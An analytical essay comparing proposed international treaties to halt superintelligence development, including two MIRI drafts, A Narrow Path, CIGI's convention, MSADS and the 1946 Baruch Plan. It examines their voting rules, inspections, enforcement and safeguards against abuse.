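In both drafts, the Director-General proposes changes to the limits on training, chips and research. If waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General can make a change immediately, and it lasts thirty days unless the council approves it for longer. Under the September draft, the council has 24 hours to seek consensus and then decides by a majority of those present, so six votes would be enough if only ten members attended. Under the November draft, either the United States or China can refuse approval, and the old limit returns.

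Neither text bars the Director-General from reissuing the same emergency change on the thirty-first day. The November text gives each council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions but does not make clear whether a member can veto an emergency change while it is in force.

Under the November draft, a single government can prevent a limit from being lowered by doing nothing, and that can do a lot of damage. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would reach a capability that had once required 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 27 times as many operations. The ban on research is supposed to slow this trend, but if it fails, someone has to keep lowering the limit.

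The drafts differ most sharply over training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which both allow under supervision. Under the September draft, a developer's government reports the run to the agency, and the run may start if the agency does not reply within thirty days. The agency can extend that period as often as it likes, but the government can appeal against excessive delay. Under the November draft, the run may start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, have approved it in writing. Either inspector can refuse, and the draft contains no specific right of appeal.

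This would affect fairly small projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a slightly larger model would need the written consent of two foreign governments, unless the technical body had made an exception for that kind of work. An inspector could refuse because the model looked dangerous or because it would compete with a company in the inspector's own country, and outsiders would not know which reason it was.

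Monitoring also moves from the agency to governments. The September agency would inspect chip facilities, interview researchers and place its own auditors in high-risk organisations. It would keep what it learned about declared training runs confidential unless it concluded that one broke the treaty. It would then send all parties enough information to judge for themselves. Under the November draft, the United States and China would conduct the interviews and supply the auditors. Each would also run a separate verification effort with its own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to both.

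Separate national verification protects against one kind of capture. If China had allies in the technical body who buried a report, American intelligence might still find the site it described. Neither government is likely to relax in the way Sagan described, because neither would trust the other to police itself. The arrangement is less reassuring for other states, which would have to rely on their own intelligence or on what two governments with a stake in the answer chose to tell them.

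In both drafts, the council decides whether a state has broken the rules. It can then demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. Only states can bring a complaint, so a company that lost its chips through a mistake would have to persuade its own government to complain or use whatever remedies its national courts offered.

Even the September agency is not a complete single authority. It monitors and adjudicates, but it has no police or soldiers and depends on states to enforce its decisions.

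### Protective Actions

Article XII, on what both drafts call Protective Actions, lets an individual state use force if it has "credible evidence" that anyone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. The state may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the facility. The target can be a party to the treaty, a state that never joined or a private group. The legal basis is the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, extended to pre-emptive action. That reading of the Charter is contested.

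The acting state does not need permission first. It also does not have to prove that the target meant to build superintelligence, because under both drafts the parties are to assume that aim whenever someone exceeds the training limits without authorisation. One state can therefore gather the evidence, decide that it is credible and carry out the attack. This is the design in the earlier error model in which any one body may act, so enforcement is hard to block, but the power is also easy to abuse.

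Force is a last resort, and except in emergencies a state must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish a statement naming the targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the attack to change a government or take territory. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements.

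Most treaties leave such threats unstated, but Scher and colleagues spell them out because they think deterrence is central to the agreement and a clear threat deters better than a vague one. Writing the threats down also let them attach conditions. They cite precedents such as Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In his August talk, Scher conceded that nobody yet knew how effective those strikes had been. Iran was also much weaker than the countries that attacked it, so the precedents help little in judging what would happen if the United States bombed a data centre in China.

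The council reviews each action afterwards for whether it was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. In the September draft, a majority can condemn the action, and the council reports to the conference of all parties. The November draft requires consensus, so a finding against the United States would need American consent. The same rule would protect a council member that cheated or attacked the wrong building.

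### A hidden cluster on a council member's territory

Suppose the warehouse with two thousand chips is in China and the former employee has gone to the American embassy. The countries could equally be reversed. China has a seat on the council in both drafts, so it would take part in deciding its own case.

Informants matter a good deal because hidden chips may be hard to find by other means. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate sites with around ten thousand H100s but are unsure about sites with a thousand. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records would not account for every chip. Scher named hidden chips as a weakness of the whole plan. He worried that the American and Chinese governments would each set some aside before the inspectors arrived and recruit top scientists for a secret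 project.

The warehouse can also finish sooner than the twelve days estimated earlier. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use a shorter number format, which doubles their speed. On that assumption, a cluster of *N* H100s needs about 11,700/*N* days to reach 10^24 FLOP. If a run on two thousand chips begins on the day the United States complains, it will reach that total just under six days later.

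The first five days are the same under both drafts. Under Article XI, the United States notifies China, the Director-General and the council. China must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. On the fifth day it replies that the chips belong to a cloud company, which uses them to run existing models for its customers and forgot to register them. The United States does not believe this and asks the council for a challenge inspection under Article X.

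The September council spends up to 24 hours looking for consensus and then votes. China votes no, but eight of the other fourteen members can outvote it. China then has 24 hours to admit the inspectors, during which foreign officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. The inspectors enter on day seven, about a day after the run has ended. By then the owner may have sent the finished model elsewhere over the internet, which searches of departing people and vehicles would not detect.

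The procedure takes seven days, mainly because it allows five for an explanation, and that is too slow for any cluster larger than about 1,700 chips. But Article X also lets a state request an inspection without asking for an explanation first. That would take about two days, one for the council and one for access, which is fast enough for clusters of up to about 5,800 chips. An American government that trusted its informant should use the shorter route, though it would risk embarrassment if China had a good explanation.

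China would still have ways to obstruct the September council. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, so China could reject one team after another unless the agency had settled a list in advance. It could persuade five other members to stay away and break the quorum. Each country has to accept only twenty challenge inspections a year unless the council raises the number, and a state with many suspicious warehouses could have inspectors use up that allowance on innocent ones.

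If the inspectors find an illegal training run, the council votes again on whether China broke the treaty. A majority can require China to give up the chips. China might refuse, and then the other states would have to decide whether to impose sanctions or use force. They would have an inspection report and a formal finding, which would make it easier for a government like Indonesia's to join the sanctions without seeming to take America's side.

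Under the November draft, the case stops on day five because a challenge inspection requires consensus and China withholds its consent. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this article, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. China can also block a finding that it broke the agreement, and therefore any resulting call for sanctions or recommendation of force. Using the invented 10% risk of capture from the earlier table, there is a 19% chance that at least one of two members who must agree will block a justified decision, and a block is almost certain when one of them is the accused.

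The veto might also protect a close ally of China or the United States, which could ask its patron to refuse an inspection. Brazil, for example, would have no vote, and the two council members could order an inspection within hours if the warehouse stood there.

The United States would still have its own intelligence, the technical body's information, and any further whistleblowers, to whom the parties must offer asylum. China has also promised not to interfere with satellites or hide sites from them, though a state running a secret data centre has already broken that promise. The United States could use this evidence to impose sanctions by itself or, if it judged the evidence credible, to take Protective Actions. The treaty has no intermediate procedure that China cannot block.

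Defenders of the November draft can reply that China would know all this. Refusing an inspection would look like an admission, and a government that expected an attack might prefer to let the inspectors in. This argument is reasonable if the chips belong to a careless cloud company. It is weaker if they belong to a secret military project, because admitting inspectors would end the project, while refusing would only risk an attack that the United States may be afraid to launch against a nuclear power.

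The September draft also ultimately depends on deterrence, since a vote does not force open a warehouse guarded by Chinese soldiers. The majority rule adds a judgement that does not come from the accuser alone. I expect this to matter most in doubtful cases, where other governments are undecided.

### Why the drafters wanted few consents

Scher and colleagues say they centralised only the functions that have to be central, such as maintaining and clarifying the limits. They treat verification differently because they think neither the United States nor China would trust an international body's word about the other. They expect each country to insist on its own analysis, so they wrote the draft to support those efforts and to take as little autonomy as possible from either country.

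They also doubt that an agency could replace national intelligence services. No treaty has created an international body that can spy well enough to reassure great powers, and they think this one does not need to, because states that understand the danger already have strong reason to watch each other.

They argue for a small council on the grounds that an agreement is most responsive and flexible when few parties have to consent to changes. This is a good argument against requiring every party's consent, as the September draft does for most amendments, but not against that draft's council, which decides by majority and gives no member a veto. By Tsebelis's reasoning, the distance between veto players' positions also matters more than the number of players, and it would be hard to find two governments with more reason to disagree about AI than these two.

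The stronger reason for the change is probably participation. Scher and colleagues write that powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests, and that no agreement is viable without both the United States and China. A treaty that let eight other states on a council send inspectors into an American military data centre would struggle to pass the Senate. If the choice is between a treaty with a veto and no treaty, the blocked inspection in the example is worth accepting, because without a treaty there would be no inspections.

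States may not accept even the weaker version. MIRI acknowledges the common objection that they lack the political will for such an agreement, but replies that policies often lack political will until they suddenly gain it. A crisis or a near miss might change minds quickly. Until then, MIRI suggests smaller steps, starting with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs.

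### The charge of authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse a system that gathers chips in a few places, monitors training and keeps track of researchers. Their main answer is that the alternative is worse. They expect that if companies continue as they are, one will build superintelligence with little public oversight. If its makers managed to control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold more power than any government has ever had. They argue that a halt would prevent this and give the world time to build better institutions.

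They add that much of the necessary power already exists. The United States conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Where a halt requires new powers, they suggest multilateral control, a narrow scope and transparency as safeguards.

For readers who share the institute's forecast, the first answer supports a halt over no halt, but it can't help them choose between the drafts because it applies equally to both. Comparing the safeguards can help with that choice. The November draft is better on scope. The September draft restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning and allows the agency to monitor researchers' whereabouts. The November draft restricts such research only if it would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect, and it mentions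 monitoring researchers' employment but not their whereabouts.

The November draft is worse on multilateral control and transparency. The United States and China receive all the information, and they can amend the treaty for every other party by agreeing between themselves. A state that objects can only leave, and it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters when it does. Nothing in the draft would stop the two governments from working together against the rest of the world. Their rivalry is the main safeguard, and it would give the least protection to countries that both wanted to control.

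### Who could lift the halt

Both drafts are of unlimited duration, and neither has an article on how the halt should end. Scher and colleagues discuss possible conditions for ending it in the report that accompanies their text. These include a research field that has been solving AI control problems for years, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. They also imagine a cautious, globally monitored project taking over development. World leaders might want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first.

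None of these conditions binds the council. Critics who prefer slow, supervised development to a halt have complained that the treaty has no exit plan. Its defenders reply that the governing body can judge the evidence for safety when it exists, and that people will know more then than any drafter does now. This is a fair answer about the technical criteria, but it leaves open who should judge the evidence.

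The September text, as it stands, would make it easy to end the halt without amending the treaty. Every party must accept an amendment, or at least not object to it. But the numerical limits count as technical details, which the Director-General and a council majority of eight can change. They could raise the training limit a thousandfold. Article I would still forbid superintelligence, but the most practical barrier to building it would be gone.

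The November rule protects better against this, since both the United States and China must agree to raise the limits. If they disagree, the halt continues. As Scher and colleagues say, this makes the halt resistant to short-term pressure. But the rule also prevents the council from tightening the limits when only one member wants to.

Both drafts also allow exemptions for training above the limit, for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, or for other activities that the Director-General considers safe. The September draft requires two thirds of the council to agree to an exemption, while the November draft lets the technical body grant one unless the United States or China objects. Neither draft rules out an exemption for a single laboratory, so the United States and China could go ahead with a joint project of their own while keeping the halt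 in force for everyone else.

A state can withdraw under Article XV if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give twelve months' notice and spend that time removing its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or making them permanently useless. Even after withdrawing, it can face Protective Actions. Critics have asked why a superpower would agree to create a power that it could never take back. The drafters reply that staying out would also put a state at a disadvantage, because members may keep and use AI chips under supervision while outsiders may not.

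That works for countries that have to import their chips, but it is less convincing for the United States and China, which would be the ones denying chips to everybody else. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and note that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions. They mention stronger options left out of the draft, such as switches inside each country's chip clusters that would let the other country shut the clusters down permanently. Such a switch would work without a council vote, but only on declared clusters, and the warehouse in the example would not have one.

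## Proposals that give the functions to separate bodies

In both MIRI drafts, the council that orders an inspection also judges the result. Some earlier proposals gave even more to one body. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, imagined an institution that alone could develop advanced AI, while its member states enforced a moratorium on everyone else. They did not address whether the moratorium was politically feasible or what laws it would need. A month later, Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a worldwide ban on training above a compute threshold and left the agency that would enforce it to later negotiations. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, that agency would be one international organisation for "monitoring, enforcement, and research".

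Four other proposals divide the functions among more bodies. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by the campaign group ControlAI and co-authors, combines national regulators with international institutions. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, lists five organs. Scholefield, Martin and Barten's Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies on a network of government institutes. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (2026), or MSADS, sets up one central organisation and gives its member states the power to stop it.

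### Separate organs and separate control

A treaty can create three organs and still leave one group of states in charge of all of them. If twenty states elect the chief inspector, the judges and the head of enforcement, each by simple majority, a coalition of eleven can fill every post with its own people. Levinson and Pildes describe a similar problem in governments where one party controls every branch. If electing the judges took two thirds of the votes instead, the coalition would need fourteen votes, and so the support of at least three other states.

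The power to dismiss officials matters as much as the power to choose them. MIRI's September draft, published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires a two-thirds majority to appoint or recall a Director-General, so a bare majority of the council could not remove one whose findings it disliked.

The four proposals differ a good deal in how much they settle.

| Proposal | Monitoring | Adjudication | Enforcement | Appointment and removal |
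|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | National regulators, under international oversight | National regulators at home, apparently a tribunal between states | National regulators | Each state for its own regulator; open for the international bodies |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | National AI safety institutes | The same institutes | The same institutes | Each government for its own institute |
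| *Framework Convention* | An agency that also sets standards | A mechanism for settling disputes | Nobody in its list of bodies | Open |
| MSADS | The central organisation and every member state | Votes among the members, or one state's own judgement | The organisation cuts off access; states use off-switches or force | Member states appoint the leaders for fixed terms; a parliament can dismiss the executive |

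### National bodies that do all three jobs

Phase 0, the first phase of *A Narrow Path*, asks countries to pass laws that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. The laws would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can escape their operators' control, and would require licences for models above a certain size. Each country would have a national regulator that is close to a single authority within its borders. It could shut down training runs or whole projects, revoke licences permanently and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, it could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

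Phase 1 adds international institutions to stop the system from collapsing under rivalry between states. These institutions appear to be a commission, a joint laboratory called GUARD and a tribunal. The plan's executive summary does not say who would choose their members or how they would vote. The tribunal would separate adjudication from the other functions only if the states that dominated the commission could not also pick the judges. Unless the commission had its own inspectors, the tribunal would have to judge a state on evidence from that state's regulator.

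Under the plan, national regulators should have "adequate independence from political decision-making". A 2025 red-team exercise, which looked for weak points in the plan, found this unrealistic in China. Chinese regulators face pressure from the central government, local governments and companies, and the agencies that oversee AI enforce the rules in campaigns that follow the priorities of the state and the Communist Party. The red-team described how a regulator might start by overlooking minor underreporting on one training run and end up unaware of, or complicit in, a project approaching superintelligence.

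It also warned about local officials, who gain from having a successful AI company in their region. Under China's 2013–2017 air pollution plan, local governments in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled air quality monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed the local authorities. I find this the most useful case in the exercise because it shows what separate control can do. The inspectors worked for a government that wanted accurate figures, and local officials could not dismiss them. In a halt, though, the violator may be the national government, and no higher authority oversees it as Beijing oversees Hebei.

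The red-team also considered that possibility. A country that depends on foreign chips has a lot to lose by breaking the treaty. It has less to lose once it can make its own, as the United States largely can already and China may soon. To address this, the red-team suggested trade restrictions, access to chips and markets, and a share of the profits from any safe and very capable system.

It recommended aiming for competence and transparency in the regulators rather than independence. China's nuclear regulators work inside Party-led ministries, but alongside international inspectors, and by most accounts they have been successful. It also suggested using the existing Party committees inside technology firms to watch for violations. These committees might well catch a company deceiving the government, but they would be no use if the government itself were violating the treaty, because the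 Party would control both them and the regulator.

The red-team also said that the United States and the leading AI laboratories may currently be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than China.

One reader of *A Narrow Path* raised a different problem. If the developer or the company that rents out the chips is responsible for shutting down a dangerous model, it will lose money by acting and may be slow to do so. The reader proposed giving the kill switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. The hospital group from the earlier example could then take its complaint to court. But a regulator that had to pay damages out of its own budget might hesitate over a real violation, while one that paid nothing would have little reason to be careful.

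The Conditional AI Safety Treaty also depends on national bodies, the AI safety institutes that several governments have to test advanced AI systems. The treaty would require audits of developers who train models above a compute threshold, and would give the network of institutes "authority to pause development". The same institute could therefore examine a model, decide that it was too dangerous and stop the work. Westover and Sheffield's warning about judging models case by case applies here.

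The rest of the proposal depends on whose development an institute can pause. If each can act only in its own country, the network amounts to a single authority in each country, and the halt is only as strong as the weakest of them. The British institute, for example, could only object to a training run in Texas, and the American institute would answer to a government that might want the run to finish.

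If any institute could pause work in any country, a violator would find it much harder to arrange protection. But a government could also use its institute to delay a foreign competitor, and could always cite safety as the reason. Deciding pauses by a vote of the whole network would reduce both dangers, but governments would then have to obey institutes they did not appoint, a concession that MIRI's November draft avoided asking of the United States and China.

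*International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that some people consider treaties between two states more feasible in the short term. An American institute and a Chinese one that could pause each other's laboratories would resemble the two inspectors in the November draft, because either could stop a run. The default would be different, because a run would continue until one of the institutes acted, and a pause could come too late for a run that takes six days.

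### An adjudicator but no enforcer

As written, CIGI's proposal comes closest to giving each function to a separate body. Countries would first agree on a general convention and then add protocols with specific obligations. The protocol on the most serious risks could include a council to make the key political decisions, a commission to give scientific advice, an agency to set standards and monitor whether states follow them, a laboratory to do joint research and a mechanism to adjudicate disputes. A core group of states could adopt this protocol first, but it should eventually apply to all states. The proposal would build on existing institutions where possible.

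In the case of the warehouse with two thousand chips, the agency would report what it found and the adjudicators would decide whether the host state had broken the rules. None of the listed bodies has the job of stopping the run. That would presumably fall to the council or to individual states. If the council had to approve sanctions, its voting rule would matter more than anything in the first two steps, because a host state with a veto could keep its chips even after the adjudicators ruled against it.

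Because the agency both writes the standards and checks compliance, it also has some reason to report that its standards are working. The council or the scientific commission could approve the standards instead, leaving the agency to report violations of another body's rules.

A body like CIGI's scientific commission already exists. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed forty experts to a scientific panel on AI, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Secretary-General recommended the experts, but the Assembly had to approve them. No state had a veto, and an official who wanted to pack the panel would have needed votes from many states.

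The United States opposed the appointments and lost by 117 votes to 2, joined only by Paraguay, according to The Republic, an American newspaper. Russia and China voted in favour. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach and said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". The panel's task is to write an annual report on existing research. If the country with the leading AI companies objects to that, it will object more strongly to a foreign agency that can inspect its data centres, especially if no great power can control the agency's appointments. CIGI's option of starting with a core group avoids this problem for a while, but a halt without the United States would not stop the companies most likely to break the limit.

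### An organisation that its members can halt

MSADS takes its method of enforcement from *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The idea resembles nuclear deterrence. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. MSADS would formally give every member state the power to sabotage such projects, and would combine this with a central institution like the one Hausenloy and colleagues proposed.

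The International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few monitored sites, far from cities, and supervise all AI research above a compute threshold. States would use the resulting systems under supervision. This would be only a partial halt, because development would stop everywhere else but continue inside the organisation unless the members or the organisation decided to pause it.

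The strategy calls for this much concentration on the grounds that inspectors probably could not enforce a ban on scattered chips. One of its examples is the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly employed about 40,000 people in a weapons programme. Western intelligence services badly underestimated the programme's size until defectors revealed it. The case shows how much a state can hide, but it is weaker evidence against inspectorates, because the convention had none.

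A better argument is that efficiency gains would expand the organisation's powers. The author estimates that improvements in training make a given set of chips about three times as effective each year, and that improvements made after training add another factor of three, for a combined factor of roughly ten. As methods improve, the threshold would fall and the organisation's exclusive authority would cover more computing. If the threshold started at MIRI's 10^24 FLOP and fell tenfold a year, it would be 10^21 after three years. On the earlier assumptions about speed, a single H100 can do that much in twelve days. An organisation that began by supervising the largest data centres would then have authority over a computer in a university basement, without any vote to extend its powers.

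MSADS would also combine jobs that the other proposals at least give to different organs. It would develop AI, monitor how states use it and punish violations by cutting off access, first to the best models, then to all advanced models and finally to chips. More serious penalties would need more votes. Its internal structure draws on the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled those industries in six countries from 1952. The Community had a strong executive, which a council of ministers could restrain on important decisions and a parliament could dismiss. MSADS's member states would appoint its leadership for fixed terms, and national authorities would watch its work.

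The main safeguard is outside the organisation. Chips and data centres would have off-switches that a minority of member states could trigger remotely. The proposal's illustrative threshold is about 30% of members, though it could be higher, even above half. A large enough minority could also vote to pause AI progress against the organisation's wishes. As a last resort, any state with suitable weapons could attack a facility without asking anyone.

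The author claims that this guards against tyranny by the organisation or anyone else. The claim has considerable merit. If one great power captured the leadership, the other states would not need the leadership's permission or a majority to act, so a friendly majority could not shield a dangerous project. In the case from the previous section, China's vote ended the matter on day five. Under MSADS, with twenty members, any six that believed the American evidence could shut the warehouse down if its chips had the off switch. Smuggled chips from before the treaty would not have one, so the only options would be sabotage or force.

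Of the four proposals, this one most clearly separates control of the bodies as well as the bodies themselves, because the power to stop the organisation belongs to people it did not appoint and cannot dismiss. However, it is polycentric and shares the weakness of any design in which a few can act without the rest.

### Mistaken and self-interested shutdowns

Mistakes are the easier problem to estimate. Suppose twenty states review evidence about a site, and each judges independently and votes as it believes. If the site is safe, each state has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is dangerous. If the site is dangerous, each has a 50% chance of being convinced, because the evidence is incomplete. These percentages are invented.

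| Votes needed, out of 20 | Chance of shutting down an innocent site | Chance of stopping a real violation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (30%) | 19.6% | 97.9% |
| 8 (40%) | 3.2% | 86.8% |
| 11 (55%) | under 0.1% | 41.2% |

With a threshold of 30%, or six votes, the members almost always catch the violator but shut down an innocent site about one time in five. Raising the threshold to eight votes prevents most of the false shutdowns but moderately lowers the chance of catching a violator. Raising it above half, which the proposal would allow, makes the switch unreliable when it is needed. The risk of a wrongful shutdown also grows with each false alarm during a long halt. After ten false alarms, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown is 89% with a six-vote threshold and 28% with an eight-vote threshold.

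The assumption that states would judge independently is doubtful. Few states can assess a distant data centre themselves, so most would rely on what the United States, China or the organisation told them. If all twenty relied on the same report, they would all share its errors, and the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 20% whatever the threshold. The organisation's plan to show all members how AI systems are being used would help with declared sites but not with hidden ones.

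A wrongful shutdown would also do more harm than under the other proposals. When thousands of companies own their own data centres, it interrupts one company. If a handful of sites run most of the world's AI, switching one off could interrupt hospitals and power grids in dozens of countries, including countries that voted against the shutdown. The members would need a rule for turning the chips back on. If that took a majority, a minority could start a shutdown but could not end it without more votes.

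States could also use the switch for their own purposes. The author says 30% is high enough to stop a handful of actors from abusing it, but that depends on how many members there are and whether they vote as blocs. In an organisation of ninety states with one vote each, the twenty-seven members of the European Union would have exactly 30% of the votes and could switch off an American or Chinese project by themselves. African or Asian states could form a bloc of the same size.

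The organisation would also divide computing power among its members by a quota that took account of population and need, so a bloc that wanted a larger share could threaten a shutdown until it got one. The threat would be most effective against the states that depended most on AI, and the arrangement needs those states to participate. Requiring votes from several regions would make this tactic harder, but it would also give each region something closer to a veto.

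The last resort has no threshold, so one member can act alone. If five members have missiles that can reach a site, and each has an independent 20% chance of misjudging the evidence, there is a 67% chance that at least one wrongly believes the site is dangerous. Most governments in that position would not attack, because they would fear the response. But that fear also makes the last resort weakest as a check on the strongest states.

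Readers of the strategy have raised this, and have also objected to its plan to press reluctant states to join by announcing in advance that force might be used. The author replies that an attack would come only after trade restrictions, cyberattacks and sabotage had failed, and that Ukraine strikes targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. That comparison is not very reassuring, because Russia and Ukraine were already at war and Russia answers with conventional missiles. The author admits being unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

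Force is also the one check on the organisation that does not depend on shared institutions or switches, and few states have it. France, which the author hopes will help to start the scheme, could threaten a captured organisation on its own. Brazil would need five other states to vote with it, and even then the organisation, with the best AI systems in the world, might have found a way to disable the switch.

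## The Baruch Plan of 1946: one world authority for atomic energy

In 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority own or manage every activity in the world that could lead to a bomb. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Like MSADS, the plan would have had one organisation both develop a dangerous technology and keep it out of national hands.

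The idea came from a committee that the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up in January 1946 under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee asked five consultants to work out a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, led them. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and three company executives. They set out their plan in March in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

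### Why the consultants preferred ownership to inspection

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system but gave up, because a country needs mostly the same mines and plants for atomic power as for atomic bombs. If states promised only not to make bombs, an inspector at a lawful plant would have to work out what its owner meant to do with the product. The consultants cited an estimate that one uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Someone would also have to track where scientists worked, and probably students too.

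The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that good people were unlikely to become inspectors, because the work would consist largely of auditing and looking for bad faith. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind and fail to recognise a new kind of plant. The inspections would also keep reminding each country that the others did not trust it, and a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own.

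Their alternative was an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that made material suitable for bombs. It would also do all research on atomic explosives, so that nobody else knew more about them. Nations and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and eventually some power reactors, under licence.

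This would have made violations much easier to recognise. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would have been breaking the rules, whatever he planned to do with the ore, so an inspector would only have had to find the mine. MIRI's limit on undeclared chips works similarly, since it applies regardless of the owner's purpose.

The argument relied on the fact that uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so a body that controlled all the uranium would control everything that depended on it. The consultants believed that rich deposits were few and that the Authority could keep track of them. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that a mining engineer on the American delegation disagreed. Prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it.

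The consultants' technical assumption about "denatured" fuel held up worse. They wanted to let nations run power reactors on this fuel, which contained an additive that made it useless for bombs until someone removed it. They thought removing the additive would take great skill, and that a country that diverted fuel from such a reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. But Wu points out that even twenty-five years later, nobody had shown in practice that denaturing worked. The consultants allowed for such mistakes by saying the line between safe and dangerous activities would have to move as knowledge improved. They did not say whether the Authority alone, a UN body or the member states could move it. Whoever had that power could enlarge the Authority's monopoly, as a falling compute threshold would enlarge the organisation in MSADS.

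If the Authority suspected a laboratory that it had no right to enter, it would have had to make a case to a body such as the International Court, which could then have asked the host country to let it in. The consultants also suggested that a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, should oversee the Authority through budgets and investigations, much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. They said almost nothing about what should happen if a country kept the inspectors out.

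### Spreading the plants among countries

An authority that owns all the dangerous plants has to put them in some country, and that country can send in soldiers. The consultants did not think the Authority could defend itself against that, since a UN guard at the gate would be only a token force.

The consultants proposed to distribute the plants and stockpiles so that no country had a large advantage. If one country seized those on its territory, the others could take over the ones on theirs. The seizure would also be an unmistakable warning, and the consultants estimated that the country would then need about a year to make enough bombs to matter. In that time the others could bomb the plant or start making bombs themselves. To lengthen the delay, the Authority would keep stockpiles small and, where practical, in a form unsuitable for weapons.

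The consultants thought the founding charter would probably have to set a plan for where the plants would go. The UN commission later agreed that the agency should not set this policy itself, because the choice affected every state's security. This is a sensible limit on a single authority, since a country that captured the Authority's management could otherwise have moved the best plants to its own territory and justified the move as a way to save money.

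The arrangement is weaker as a check on the Authority's managers. If one power took over the Authority from within, other host countries could seize the plants on their territory in response, but outsiders could not easily tell a defensive seizure from an aggressive one. Countries without plants could not respond this way.

The plan would also have taken years to begin working. In 1946 the main American plants were in Tennessee and Washington State, and the consultants reassured readers that the United States would still have them if the plan collapsed during the transition. They admitted that other countries could feel more secure only once the Authority had built similar plants inside their borders. Until then, the Soviet Union would have had to trust the Americans to carry it out.

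The method transfers badly to AI, mainly because there would be much less time to respond. A country that seized a uranium plant would have needed about a year to make bombs, whereas an illegal training run could finish within days. Deterrence would also help less. Governments could hope that their own bombs would deter a country that had seized a plant, but if one country used seized chips to train a superintelligence, the others would hardly be safer if they trained several more with their share of the chips.

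### What Baruch added

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, did not intend to be a "messenger boy" for a report other people had written. In his speech of 14 June 1946, published as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority but loosened its ownership of mines, which mining companies had opposed. The Authority would instead have "dominion" over raw materials, and the form of control would depend on the deposit.

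Baruch's main addition was a set of penalties, agreed in advance by states, for possessing a bomb or the material for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, or running a dangerous project without its licence. Under the UN Charter, any permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of itself or an ally. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for atomic violations only. He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left too little time for debate.

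The American proposal divided power between two bodies. The Authority would run the plants and detect violations, and the Security Council would decide by majority what to do about them. But this division offered little protection to a permanent member that expected to lose the vote, because the same majority might control both bodies.

Everyone in the Acheson and Lilienthal groups opposed the penalties when they met Baruch's team. According to Wu, they apparently thought penalties were unworkable in the political conditions of the time. The consultants had assumed that a serious violation would probably lead to war, and they regarded their plan as a warning system. Lilienthal and Acheson argued that absolute security was impossible. Baruch answered that the public should know how little the warning amounted to. Of the military chiefs he consulted, General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz had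 doubts about penalties, while General Spaatz supported them. Truman sided with Baruch.

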